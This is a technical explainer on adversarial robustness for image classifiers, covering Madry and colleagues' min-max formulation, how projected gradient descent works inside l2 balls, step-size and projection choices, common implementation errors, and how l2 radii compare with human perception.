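# Projected gradient descent and l2-bounded perturbations: the adversarial-robustness framework and its uses beyond classifiers

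## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what did Madry and colleagues propose?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made deliberately to a machine-learning model's input so that its output is wrong. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such altered inputs adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined finding these changes and training classifiers to withstand them into a single optimisation problem. Their main tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that takes repeated small steps towards higher error and moves back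 into a permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Researchers have since used PGD to make images, test human vision and perturb the inside of neural networks.

### Images, losses and distances

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test collection, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, and each small photograph in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Such a list is a vector, written x, and we can think of it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

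A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label. It predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts its many parameters, θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

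Ordinary training computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For an MNIST digit, this gives 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in neural networks, finds these numbers efficiently.

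Calling a perturbation "small" requires a measure of distance. If a three-pixel image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the perturbation δ is the difference, (0.3, 0, −0.4). Its l2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.4. The perturbation (0.4, 0.4, −0.4) has the same l-infinity distance but a larger l2 distance, about 0.69, because l2 distance depends on the changes to all the pixels, not only the largest change.

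The l2 ball of radius ε around x contains every point whose l2 distance from x is at most ε. For an image with three pixels, the l2 ball is a solid sphere and the l-infinity ball is a cube. If the sphere has radius 0.5 and the cube extends 0.4 from x in each direction, both perturbations fit in the cube, but the first lies on the surface of the sphere and the second lies outside it. An attack on images usually also requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so it searches only the part of the ball that contains valid images.

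### Attacks before 2017

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject to work on spam rather than photographs. In 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so an attacker only has to change the words with the largest weights. For some years it seemed plausible that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion the testers could devise worked on 0.025% of the files. They attribute this low rate to the attack, which was in effect designed for linear classifiers.

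An attack that followed the gradient did much better. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described a procedure that starts from a malicious file and takes a step that lowers the detector's suspicion score. If the result lies farther than a set distance from the original, the procedure projects it back onto the boundary of the allowed region. This is essentially PGD, though the paper did not call it that. The distance was l1, the sum of the absolute changes, rather than l2 or l-infinity. For a PDF file, it equals the number of keywords the attacker has added, since the attacker could only add keywords; removing them tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear detector.

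Neural networks appeared much harder to evade in this experiment because their scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, it found many more evasions. A search can therefore fail because of its own limitations, even when the classifier can be evaded.

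Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. They minimised the l2 size of the perturbation while requiring the network to give the altered image a chosen wrong label and the pixels to stay between 0 and 1. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected visible changes to the objects or the background, but the changes they found were hard to see.

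Their MNIST results show how much the direction of a perturbation matters. They report RMS distance, which is the l2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For one small network, perturbations averaging 0.058 (an l2 distance of about 1.6) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors. The altered images also caused errors in networks that had not been used to make them, at rates from 2% to 87% across the pairs of models in their table.

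Finding an adversarial perturbation can mean solving either of two problems. The first is to find the smallest change that produces a mistake. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restated the search by Szegedy and colleagues in this form and built stronger attacks for several distances, including l2. The second is to find the most damaging change within a fixed budget, where the allowed changes form a ball around the input. Biggio and Roli argue that a test of security needs the second. An attacker with budget to spare has no reason to stop just across the boundary between two labels, and an evaluator who raises the budget step by step can measure the remaining accuracy at each radius.

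A fast way of spending such a budget came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They traced the weakness of neural networks to behaviour that is close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, an attacker can push every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error, and the effects add up. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score moves by εmn. The change to any one pixel stays at ε however large the image is, while the total effect grows with the number of pixels. Their fast gradient sign method applies this to a network in one step:

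δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The formula gives the exact worst-case perturbation in an l-infinity ball if the loss is linear there. Perturbations with ε = 0.25 made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images. Training on a mixture of normal and perturbed images reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

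Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the method repeatedly. At each step they recomputed the gradient, changed each pixel by one grey level out of 255, and clipped any pixel that had moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this caused more errors than a single step when ε was small or moderate. By 2016, both parts of PGD, the repeated gradient step and the return to the allowed set, had been published more than once.

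### Planning for the worst case

The other half of the 2017 proposal has older roots in statistics. From 1939 on, Abraham Wald developed a theory of decisions in which the statistician picks the rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. Robust optimisation, which became a separate discipline in the 1970s, applies the same idea to engineering and planning problems with imprecise data. The planner specifies an "uncertainty set" of values the data might take and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome over that set.

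For a linear classifier with score w·x, the most that a perturbation in an l2 ball of radius ε can lower the score is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. Planning for the worst case therefore amounts to discouraging large weights, which practitioners already did for other reasons. Biggio and Roli credit Xu and colleagues (2009) with proving this kind of equivalence for support vector machines. There is no such formula for a deep network, so one has to search for the worst perturbation.

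Two papers from November 2015 applied this reasoning to neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, trained a network to minimise its loss on the worst input within a ball around each training example, and gave one-step approximations to that input for l2, l-infinity and l1 balls. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived nearly the same objective from robust optimisation, with the ball as the uncertainty set. They also used a single step, because a full search at every update seemed impractical, but they mention PGD as an option.

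### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues state the objective like this:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the classifier's loss on the perturbed input, scored against the original label y. This assumes that no allowed perturbation changes what the image shows. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all δ with l2 size at most ε. The maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause. E is the average of that loss over pairs of images and labels drawn from the population that the classifier will encounter. The outer minimum means choosing the parameters θ that make this average as low as possible.

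The maximum is inside the average, so every image gets its own worst perturbation. It is also inside the minimum, which means the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing the finished classifier.

The formula therefore specifies most of a threat model, a description of the attacker that Biggio and Roli divide into goal, knowledge and capability. In the min-max problem, the attacker's goal is to make the loss high, without targeting a particular wrong label. The set S defines the attacker's capability. Taking the maximum over S corresponds to an attacker who knows everything about the model, including its parameters, which security researchers call a white-box attack. Attackers who can only query the model, or who build their perturbations on a substitute network, must still choose points from S, so they cannot raise the loss above that maximum.

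Attack and defence are then two parts of one problem. Attacking a network means solving the inner maximisation for a given θ. The fast gradient sign method attempts this in one step, and the iterated version does so more thoroughly, so one can compare attacks by the loss each reaches within the same set. The defender solves the outer minimisation, in practice through adversarial training, which finds a bad perturbation for each image in the current batch, updates the parameters on the perturbed images, and repeats. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples is the special case in which the defender replaces the inner problem with its linear approximation.

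### What was new

Neither the formula nor the attack was new. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both Wald and the two 2015 papers for the formula. Biggio and Roli remark that researchers on deep networks had "independently re-discovered" iterated attacks with projected gradients, and cite the 2017 paper as the example. Their own algorithm dates from 2013, which supports their claim.

Mądry and colleagues changed how the formula was used. Much of the earlier work on defences had focused on stopping a known attack, whereas they start from a set of changes and look for a classifier that no member of the set can fool, whatever method the attacker used to find it. If the cross-entropy loss on an image stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) at every point of the ball, the true label has a probability above one half at every point. It is therefore always the most probable label, and no allowed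 perturbation can change the answer.

The guarantee holds only if the maximum has actually been found. PGD returns one point with high loss, but a worse one may exist elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues argue from experiments with many random starting points that PGD comes close to the maximum, and they conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. These experiments support the guarantee but don't prove it.

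Madry and colleagues' criticism of the 2015 work shows how much measured robustness depends on the inner search. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy against l-infinity perturbations of 0.7, measured with the one-step attack. But when pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier could then tell the digits apart, so the 70% accuracy was a result of the attack's weakness.

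Although S can be any set, Mądry and colleagues trained their networks only against l-infinity balls, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 intensity levels on CIFAR-10. They chose S to approximate similarity as people perceive it, and said that better notions of such similarity remained to be found. They also tested the trained networks on l2-bounded perturbations. The MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at an l2 radius of 4.5, where some of the altered digits might confuse a person. That radius is enough to turn twenty pixels from black to white, whereas the perturbations used in training changed each pixel by at most 0.3. The network therefore had some resistance to changes it had never met in training, at least against PGD attacks, but this result doesn't show what training on l2 balls would achieve.

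## How does projected gradient descent work inside an l2 ball?

Each round of projected gradient descent takes a step that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the ball. Both operations have simple exact formulas when the ball uses l2 distance. Raising the loss is gradient ascent, but *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that people working on adversarial attacks call it descent anyway.

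### The step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point, x + δ. A small move s changes the loss by about g·s, the sum over pixels of the gradient times the change. The attacker looks for the move s, of l2 length at most α, that maximizes g·s.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that g·s is at most ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, and that the two are equal only when s points in the same direction as g. No move of length α can therefore gain more than α‖g‖₂, and exactly one move gains that much:

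s = α · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing g by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, so α is simply the distance moved.

If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately, the best move is α · sign(g), the fast gradient sign step. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives both steps this way. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), gives the general rule of choosing the allowed move with the largest inner product with the gradient.

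The l2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas the sign step changes all pixels equally, including those that hardly affect the loss. This makes the sign step a poor choice inside an l2 ball. If 1% of the pixels carry nearly all of the gradient, in equal shares, a sign step gains only about a tenth as much as an l2 step of the same l2 length.

These formulas are exact only if the loss is linear. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) use the same formula in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes...* to estimate that a perturbation of length ε can shift a model's prediction of a brain response by at most ε‖g‖₂. They warn that for larger perturbations, the model's curvature can change both the best direction and the size of the shift. PGD handles this by taking short steps and computing a new gradient after each one.

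The textbook projected gradient method adds αg without dividing by the length of g, so its steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. In *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, a discussion among users of the attack library CleverHans, one participant objected that a search with normalised steps isn't projected gradient descent. The same participant conceded that the difference hardly matters under l2 distance, because normalising amounts to choosing a separate step size for each example. However, if the loss peaks inside the ball, steps of constant length can jump back and forth across the peak without settling. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes a similar point about sign steps, which can fail to converge even on convex problems where an ordinary gradient method with suitable step sizes would succeed.

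### The projection

To project δ onto the ball is to replace it with the nearest point of the ball. If ‖δ‖₂ is at most ε, that point is δ itself. Otherwise, let z be any point in the ball. Its length is at most ε, so by the triangle inequality its distance from δ is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε. Shrinking δ to length ε without changing its direction gives a point at exactly this distance, so no other point can be nearer. One formula covers both cases:

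δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

Projecting a perturbation back onto the l2 ball shrinks every coordinate by the same proportion, so the perturbation gets smaller but keeps its pattern. Projection onto an l-infinity ball clips each coordinate separately to the range from −ε to ε, which generally changes the pattern.

### A two-pixel example

Consider an image with two pixels and a classifier with two labels. The margin m is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one, so the classifier is right when m is positive. Let

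m = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.6

At x = (0.5, 0.6) the margin is 0.3. The margin's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so moving straight towards the boundary lowers the margin by 5 times the distance moved. The boundary is therefore 0.3/5 = 0.06 away. Raising the cross-entropy loss means lowering the margin, so the normalised step direction is −(0.6, 0.8) at every point.

In this example, ε = 0.1, α = 0.08, and the random start is δ = (0.08, −0.02). This start happens to help the classifier by raising the margin to 0.46. Each step subtracts (0.048, 0.064) from δ.

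| Step | δ before projection | Its length | Factor | δ after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0.080, −0.020) | 0.46 |
| 1 | (0.032, −0.084) | 0.090 | 1 | (0.032, −0.084) | 0.06 |
| 2 | (−0.016, −0.148) | 0.149 | 0.672 | (−0.011, −0.099) | −0.130 |
| 3 | (−0.059, −0.163) | 0.174 | 0.576 | (−0.034, −0.094) | −0.178 |

The first step stays inside the ball, so the projection changes nothing and the margin falls by the full 0.4. The second step lowers the margin to −0.34 but ends outside the ball, and the projection shrinks δ back to length 0.1, which raises the margin to −0.130. The margin is still negative, so the classifier is now wrong. The third step also leaves the ball, and the projection returns δ to a different point on the edge, where the margin is −0.178.

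The best perturbation is 0.1 times the step direction, (−0.06, −0.08), which gives a margin of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A fourth step would bring the margin to −0.193. Once δ is on the edge of the ball, each step multiplies the angle between δ and the best direction by about ε/(ε + α), which is 0.56 here. Longer steps would shrink the angle faster in this example because the gradient's direction is constant. In a deep network the direction changes from point to point, so a long step may end where the gradient it followed no longer applies.

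An l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 allows both pixels to fall by 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, to −0.4. The l2 ball of the same radius allows a reduction of only 0.5. It excludes the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1), which has an l2 length of 0.141.

### The full algorithm

The inputs are an image x with label y, the radius ε, the step size α, the number of steps T and the number of starts R.

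1. Draw a random δ from the ball, and clip every pixel of x + δ to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input.
3. Take the step: δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂.
4. Project: δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).
5. Clip every pixel of x + δ to the range 0 to 1, and update δ to match.
6. Repeat from 2 until the search has taken T steps.
7. Repeat from 1 until the search has used R starts, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

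Torchattacks, an open-source attack library, performs the first six operations in this order and returns the last point. The training code of ARES, another library, can instead keep the best point found so far, in case the final step lowers the loss.

Random starts matter most when the model was trained against the attack. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that if the attack always starts from the original image, training can flatten the loss at that point and leave it steep nearby. An attack starting there would then begin with a misleading gradient.

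Torchattacks picks a starting point by choosing a random direction and then a distance from the centre, with every distance up to ε equally likely. A comment in the code calls this a uniformly random point, but in high dimensions a point drawn uniformly by volume would almost always lie near the edge. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, more than half of the ball's volume is in the outermost 0.03% of its radius. Either kind of start can work if the steps are long enough to cross the ball.

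Restarts help because different starts can lead to different local maxima. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on their MNIST network with l-infinity attacks. With 40 steps, accuracy under attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. With 100 steps, it was 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with 20. They used only one start per image during training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

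The evaluator should combine restarts image by image. If one run fools the classifier on images A and B and another on B and C, the classifier has failed on all three. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps and three restarts and keeps the worst result for each example.

The algorithm above is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to produce a chosen label t, so it lowers L(θ, x + δ, t). In code, this means replacing the label and reversing the sign of the loss. The two attacks are the same when there are only two labels, but with ten, a targeted search may find an error that the untargeted one misses. An attacker can also use the margin as the loss, as Carlini and Wagner did. Mądry and colleagues tried these variants on the MNIST network with 40 steps and one start. The resulting accuracies were similar, at 92.7% for their targeted attack,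 94.0% for the margin loss and 93.2% for ordinary cross-entropy.

### Step size and number of steps

Two points in the ball can be up to 2ε apart, so a search that may start anywhere needs a total step length, αT, of at least 2ε to be able to reach every other point. In their l2 tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, so that the search could reach the edge from any start and still move along it. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied similar reasoning to 40-step l-infinity attacks, using steps of ε/40 when starting from the original image and 2ε/40 when starting from a random point.

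This reasoning assumes that the steps all point the same way. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) assumes instead that their directions are unrelated. The distance covered in T steps of size α is then typically α√T, as in a random walk. Reaching the edge from the centre requires α = ε/√T, which the paper doubles for safety. For the 16 steps it used, the doubled value is α = ε/2, giving a total step length of 8ε. The paper acknowledges that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false. The assumption is still useful as a precaution, because real gradients fall somewhere between pointing the same way and being unrelated.

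Steps well above the minimum size also worked better in a direct comparison. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ran l2 PGD for 150 steps on three MNIST models and three CIFAR-10 models, with six step sizes from ε down to ε/75 and ten random starts for each. Steps of ε/4 gave the lowest accuracy, or close to it, on every model. At that size the 150 steps have a total length of 37.5ε, compared with 2ε at the smallest size. The test focused on large radii, and the best size could be different with fewer steps. Some later attacks adjust the step size during the search instead of fixing it in advance.

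The number of steps is harder to choose in advance. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong l-infinity attack may need an upper limit of thousands of steps to measure robustness accurately. But in the online tutorial's test of an adversarially trained MNIST model, going from 20 steps to 40 raised the error rate only from 2.83% to 2.86%. The tutorial explains that most of the examples had already reached the edge of the ball. In an l2 ball, however, the search can reach the edge before it reaches the optimum. In the two-pixel example, the search was on the edge at −0.130 after the second step, but it still had to cover more than a third of the distance between the original image's boundary crossing at zero and the optimum.

 

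### Keeping the pixels valid

To keep the image inside both the l2 ball and the box of valid images, the algorithm projects onto the ball and then clips to the box. Clipping never moves the image out of the ball. Each original pixel lies between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move a changed pixel back towards its original value. No coordinate of δ grows in magnitude, so the l2 norm of δ doesn't grow either.

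Projecting onto the ball and then clipping usually doesn't give the nearest point in the overlap between the ball and the valid pixel range. Suppose x = (0.95, 0.5), ε = 0.1, and a step produces δ = (0.12, 0.09), which has length 0.15. Projection multiplies δ by 2/3, giving (0.08, 0.06). The first pixel would then be 1.03, so clipping it to 1 reduces its change to 0.05. The final perturbation, (0.05, 0.06), has length 0.078 and leaves about a fifth of the budget unused. The nearest point in the overlap is (0.05, 0.087), which has the full length of 0.1.

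Further steps may not recover the lost length. If the gradient keeps pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and α is 0.05, the search settles at about (0.05, 0.076), which has a length of 0.091. Each step moves the first pixel out of range, and the projection shrinks the second pixel's change to make room for an excess that clipping then removes, though smaller steps lose less length this way.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) describes the reverse order, clipping to the box first and then projecting onto the ball, which also gives a valid point. The projection shrinks δ, which moves every pixel towards its original value, so no pixel leaves the valid range. In the example this gives about (0.049, 0.087), which is much closer to the exact answer but still slightly off.

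*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) treats exact projection onto the ball and the box as a single problem. If clipping alone brings δ into the ball, the clipped point is the answer. Otherwise, the solution is to divide δ by 1 + λ and then clip, with λ chosen so that the clipped perturbation has length ε. Because λ is a single number, a computer can find it quickly by bisection.

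Croce and Hein show that, for l1 balls, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the pixel range prevents the search from reaching part of the allowed set. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range makes attacks stronger in almost all their comparisons. They expect the pixel range to matter most for l1, where a typical radius is 12, compared with 0.5 for l2. Clipping after projection is therefore probably a minor problem for l2 attacks at radius 0.5, but it could matter more for larger balls or for images with many pure black or white pixels.

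### Common implementation errors

A faulty attack usually makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so these errors are easy to miss.

Using the raw gradient can make the steps too small. AI Village's tutorial *The Moat for AI*, which uses CIFAR-sized images, reports gradients with l2 lengths from 0.003 down to 0.000002, so adding a multiple of the raw gradient barely changed the images. The problem is worse when the classifier is confident. With two labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times as long as the margin gradient, where p is the probability of the true label, so at p = 0.9999 it is only a ten-thousandth as long.

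Dividing by ‖g‖₂ solves the problem unless the gradient is exactly zero, which can happen when the computer rounds p to 1. The attack then stays at its starting point, and the evaluator may count the image as robust. To avoid dividing by zero, programmers add a small constant to ‖g‖₂, such as the 10⁻¹⁰ used in Torchattacks. Even a constant of 10⁻⁵ would cut the step to a sixth of its intended length for the smallest gradient in the AI Village tutorial.

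Another error is to compute one gradient length for the whole batch instead of a separate length for each image. Images with large gradients then get nearly all of the movement. In a batch of two images with the longest and shortest gradients from the AI Village tutorial, the first would move almost the full α and the second about 1,500 times less. The same mistake in the projection limits the combined length of all the perturbations to ε, so in a batch of 100 equally perturbed images, each perturbation can be only ε/10 long. Averaging the loss over the batch, as Torchattacks and ARES do, divides every gradient by the batch size, but this is harmless if the code then normalises each image's gradient separately.

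If the steps are too short in total, the search stays inside a smaller ball than the one the evaluator reports. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes left perturbations well short of ε. Library defaults need checking for the same reason. Foolbox defaults to 50 l2 steps of 0.025ε, a total of 1.25ε, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre but not to cross the ball from a random start on the far side. Torchattacks defaults to a radius of 1.0 and ten steps of 0.2. If a user raises the radius to 5 but keeps the step size, the total length is still 2, so a search that starts from the original image cannot get even halfway to the edge.

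An l2 radius depends on the pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues measure MNIST pixels from 0 to 1 but CIFAR-10 pixels from 0 to 255, including in their l2 tests, so a radius of 100 for CIFAR-10 equals about 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 1. Mixing up the scales makes the allowed perturbation 255 times too large or too small.

A subtler version of this problem arises because many classifiers expect each colour channel to have its mean subtracted and then be divided by its standard deviation. If the attack measures distance after this conversion and every channel's standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 allows an l2 distance of only 0.125 in the original pixels. If the standard deviations differ between channels, the allowed set is a stretched ball in pixel space. ARES avoids this by converting the image inside the model's forward pass, so the step, projection and clipping all work on ordinary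 pixel values.

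## How large is an l2 ball, and does it match what people see?

A standard radius for CIFAR-10 images is 0.5. Each image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation on the edge of this ball has an RMS distance of 0.5/√3,072 = 0.009. If spread evenly, it moves every value by 2.3 of the 255 grey levels. An attacker could instead change only one pixel, moving its red, green and blue values by 74 levels each.

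ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. A common radius for these images is 3, which is an RMS distance of 0.0077, or about two grey levels. The same ball allows three pixels to turn from black to white, because that changes nine values by 1, a distance of √9 = 3. It also allows every value in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to move by 44 levels.

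### Why the radius grows with the image

Suppose we enlarge an image and its perturbation by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block. At the same display size, both look the same as before, but there are four times as many squared differences, so the l2 distance doubles. The RMS distance stays the same. To allow the same RMS distance at every image size, the radius has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of values, d. A 224-by-224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on the photograph.

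Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that the radius of an lp ball should grow as d to the power 1/p, where d is the input dimension. The radius therefore grows as √d for l2 and stays constant for l-infinity. This keeps the ratio of the image's norm to the perturbation's norm constant, which they suggest could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

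With the scaled radius, though, the attacker's task gets easier as images get larger. In an untrained network, each of the d derivatives in the gradient is about 1/√d in size, so the gradient's l2 length hardly depends on image size. The radius ε grows as √d, so the damage ε‖g‖₂ does too. (Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, but they assumed a fixed average weight, and weights usually shrink as the number of inputs rises.) Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but weakened with stronger regularisation.

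Newer measurements support this. For one set of food photographs, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the mean squared change needed to cause an error fell from 0.000315 at a resolution of 64 pixels to 0.000057 at 400 pixels, so the RMS distance fell by more than half. A radius that follows the √d rule is therefore a more demanding test on large images than on small ones.

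The table converts some radii from published work.

| Images | Values | l2 radius | RMS distance | RMS in grey levels | Pixels that can go from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2 | 0.071 | 18 | 4 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4.5 | 0.161 | 41 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1 | 0.0180 | 4.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3 | 0.0077 | 2.0 | 3 |
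| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 4 |

These numbers are largely conventions. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call the choice of radius arbitrary and cite evidence that people can sometimes see changes that researchers had assumed were invisible. Training with too small a radius leaves the model fragile, while too large a radius reduces accuracy. They also doubt that one radius suits every image, since some images are more ambiguous than others. Their method sets the training radius for each image to its current margin, the distance from the image to the nearest point where the classifier makes a mistake.

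### Converting between norms

For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's l2 norm equals its l-infinity norm when only one value changes, and is √d times as large when all d values change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. The standard l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.0314, which allows any perturbation inside a cube. At the corners of the cube, where every value has moved by the full amount, the l2 distance from the centre is 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. For a random point in the cube, it is typically about 1.0.

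The cube and the l2 ball of radius 0.5 overlap, but neither contains the other. The ball includes a change of 0.5 to a single value, 16 times what the cube allows, while the cube's corners are more than three times as far from the center as the edge of the ball. An l2 ball needs a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the cube and at most 0.031 to fit inside it. Robust accuracy in one set is therefore a poor guide to the exact figure for the other.

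### Why researchers use l2

Much of the l2 ball's appeal is mathematical. The squared l2 distance is smooth everywhere, so we can include it in a loss and optimise it with gradients. Projecting onto the ball only requires rescaling δ. Rotating the coordinate axes leaves l2 distances unchanged, and so does rewriting an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies with a suitably scaled Fourier or cosine transform. The l2 ball therefore has the same shape and size in pixel and frequency coordinates, whereas an l-infinity cube aligned with the pixel axes doesn't line up with the frequency axes.

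An l2 radius can also be compared with Gaussian noise. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an input's d values, perturbations of the same l2 length are equally likely, and in high dimensions nearly all perturbations have a length close to σ√d. A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.009. This comparison only describes the size of the ball, because random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same length.

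### Where l2 distance and perception disagree

Hardly anyone would notice a one-pixel sideways shift in a 224 × 224 image whose left half is black and right half is white. But the shift completely changes one column of 224 pixels in all three color channels, so the l2 distance is √(224 × 3) = 25.9, more than eight times the standard radius.

A change of meaning can require a smaller l2 distance than the harmless shift. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry, at 22. Random noise of the same l2 length left both photographs looking the same as before. These distances are six to seven times the standard radius of 3, so the swaps don't show that standard balls contain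 changes of meaning. However, a ball large enough to include the harmless shift would also include the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues add that smaller objects can be covered up with smaller l2 changes.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment that compared several distance measures with the point at which people just notice a difference. Neither the pixel norms nor SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, matched people's judgements. The p = 3 norm came closest, but its fit still varied a good deal.

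A norm also limits only the total change, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept an l1 budget fixed and added a cap on the change to each value. With caps of 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary classifiers kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%, so the large local changes were mostly unnecessary. An l2 ball also allows concentrated changes, though l2 attacks usually spread their changes more widely than l1 attacks do.

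### When the true label changes inside the ball

The min-max problem assumes that no allowed perturbation changes what the image shows. If one does, a classifier that gives the same answer across the whole ball must be wrong somewhere in it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study these errors in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not.

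They first show the problem with two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point lies on from the point's length, but it leaves ten of the 500 coordinates out of the calculation. It still gets nearly every test point right. An attacker can increase the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it lies on the outer one, and the classifier's output will still be "inner". On the outer sphere, the attacker can shift a point's length into the ignored coordinates, so that the point stays on its sphere but the output wrongly changes to "inner". An evaluator who looks only for changed outputs would find the second error and miss the first.

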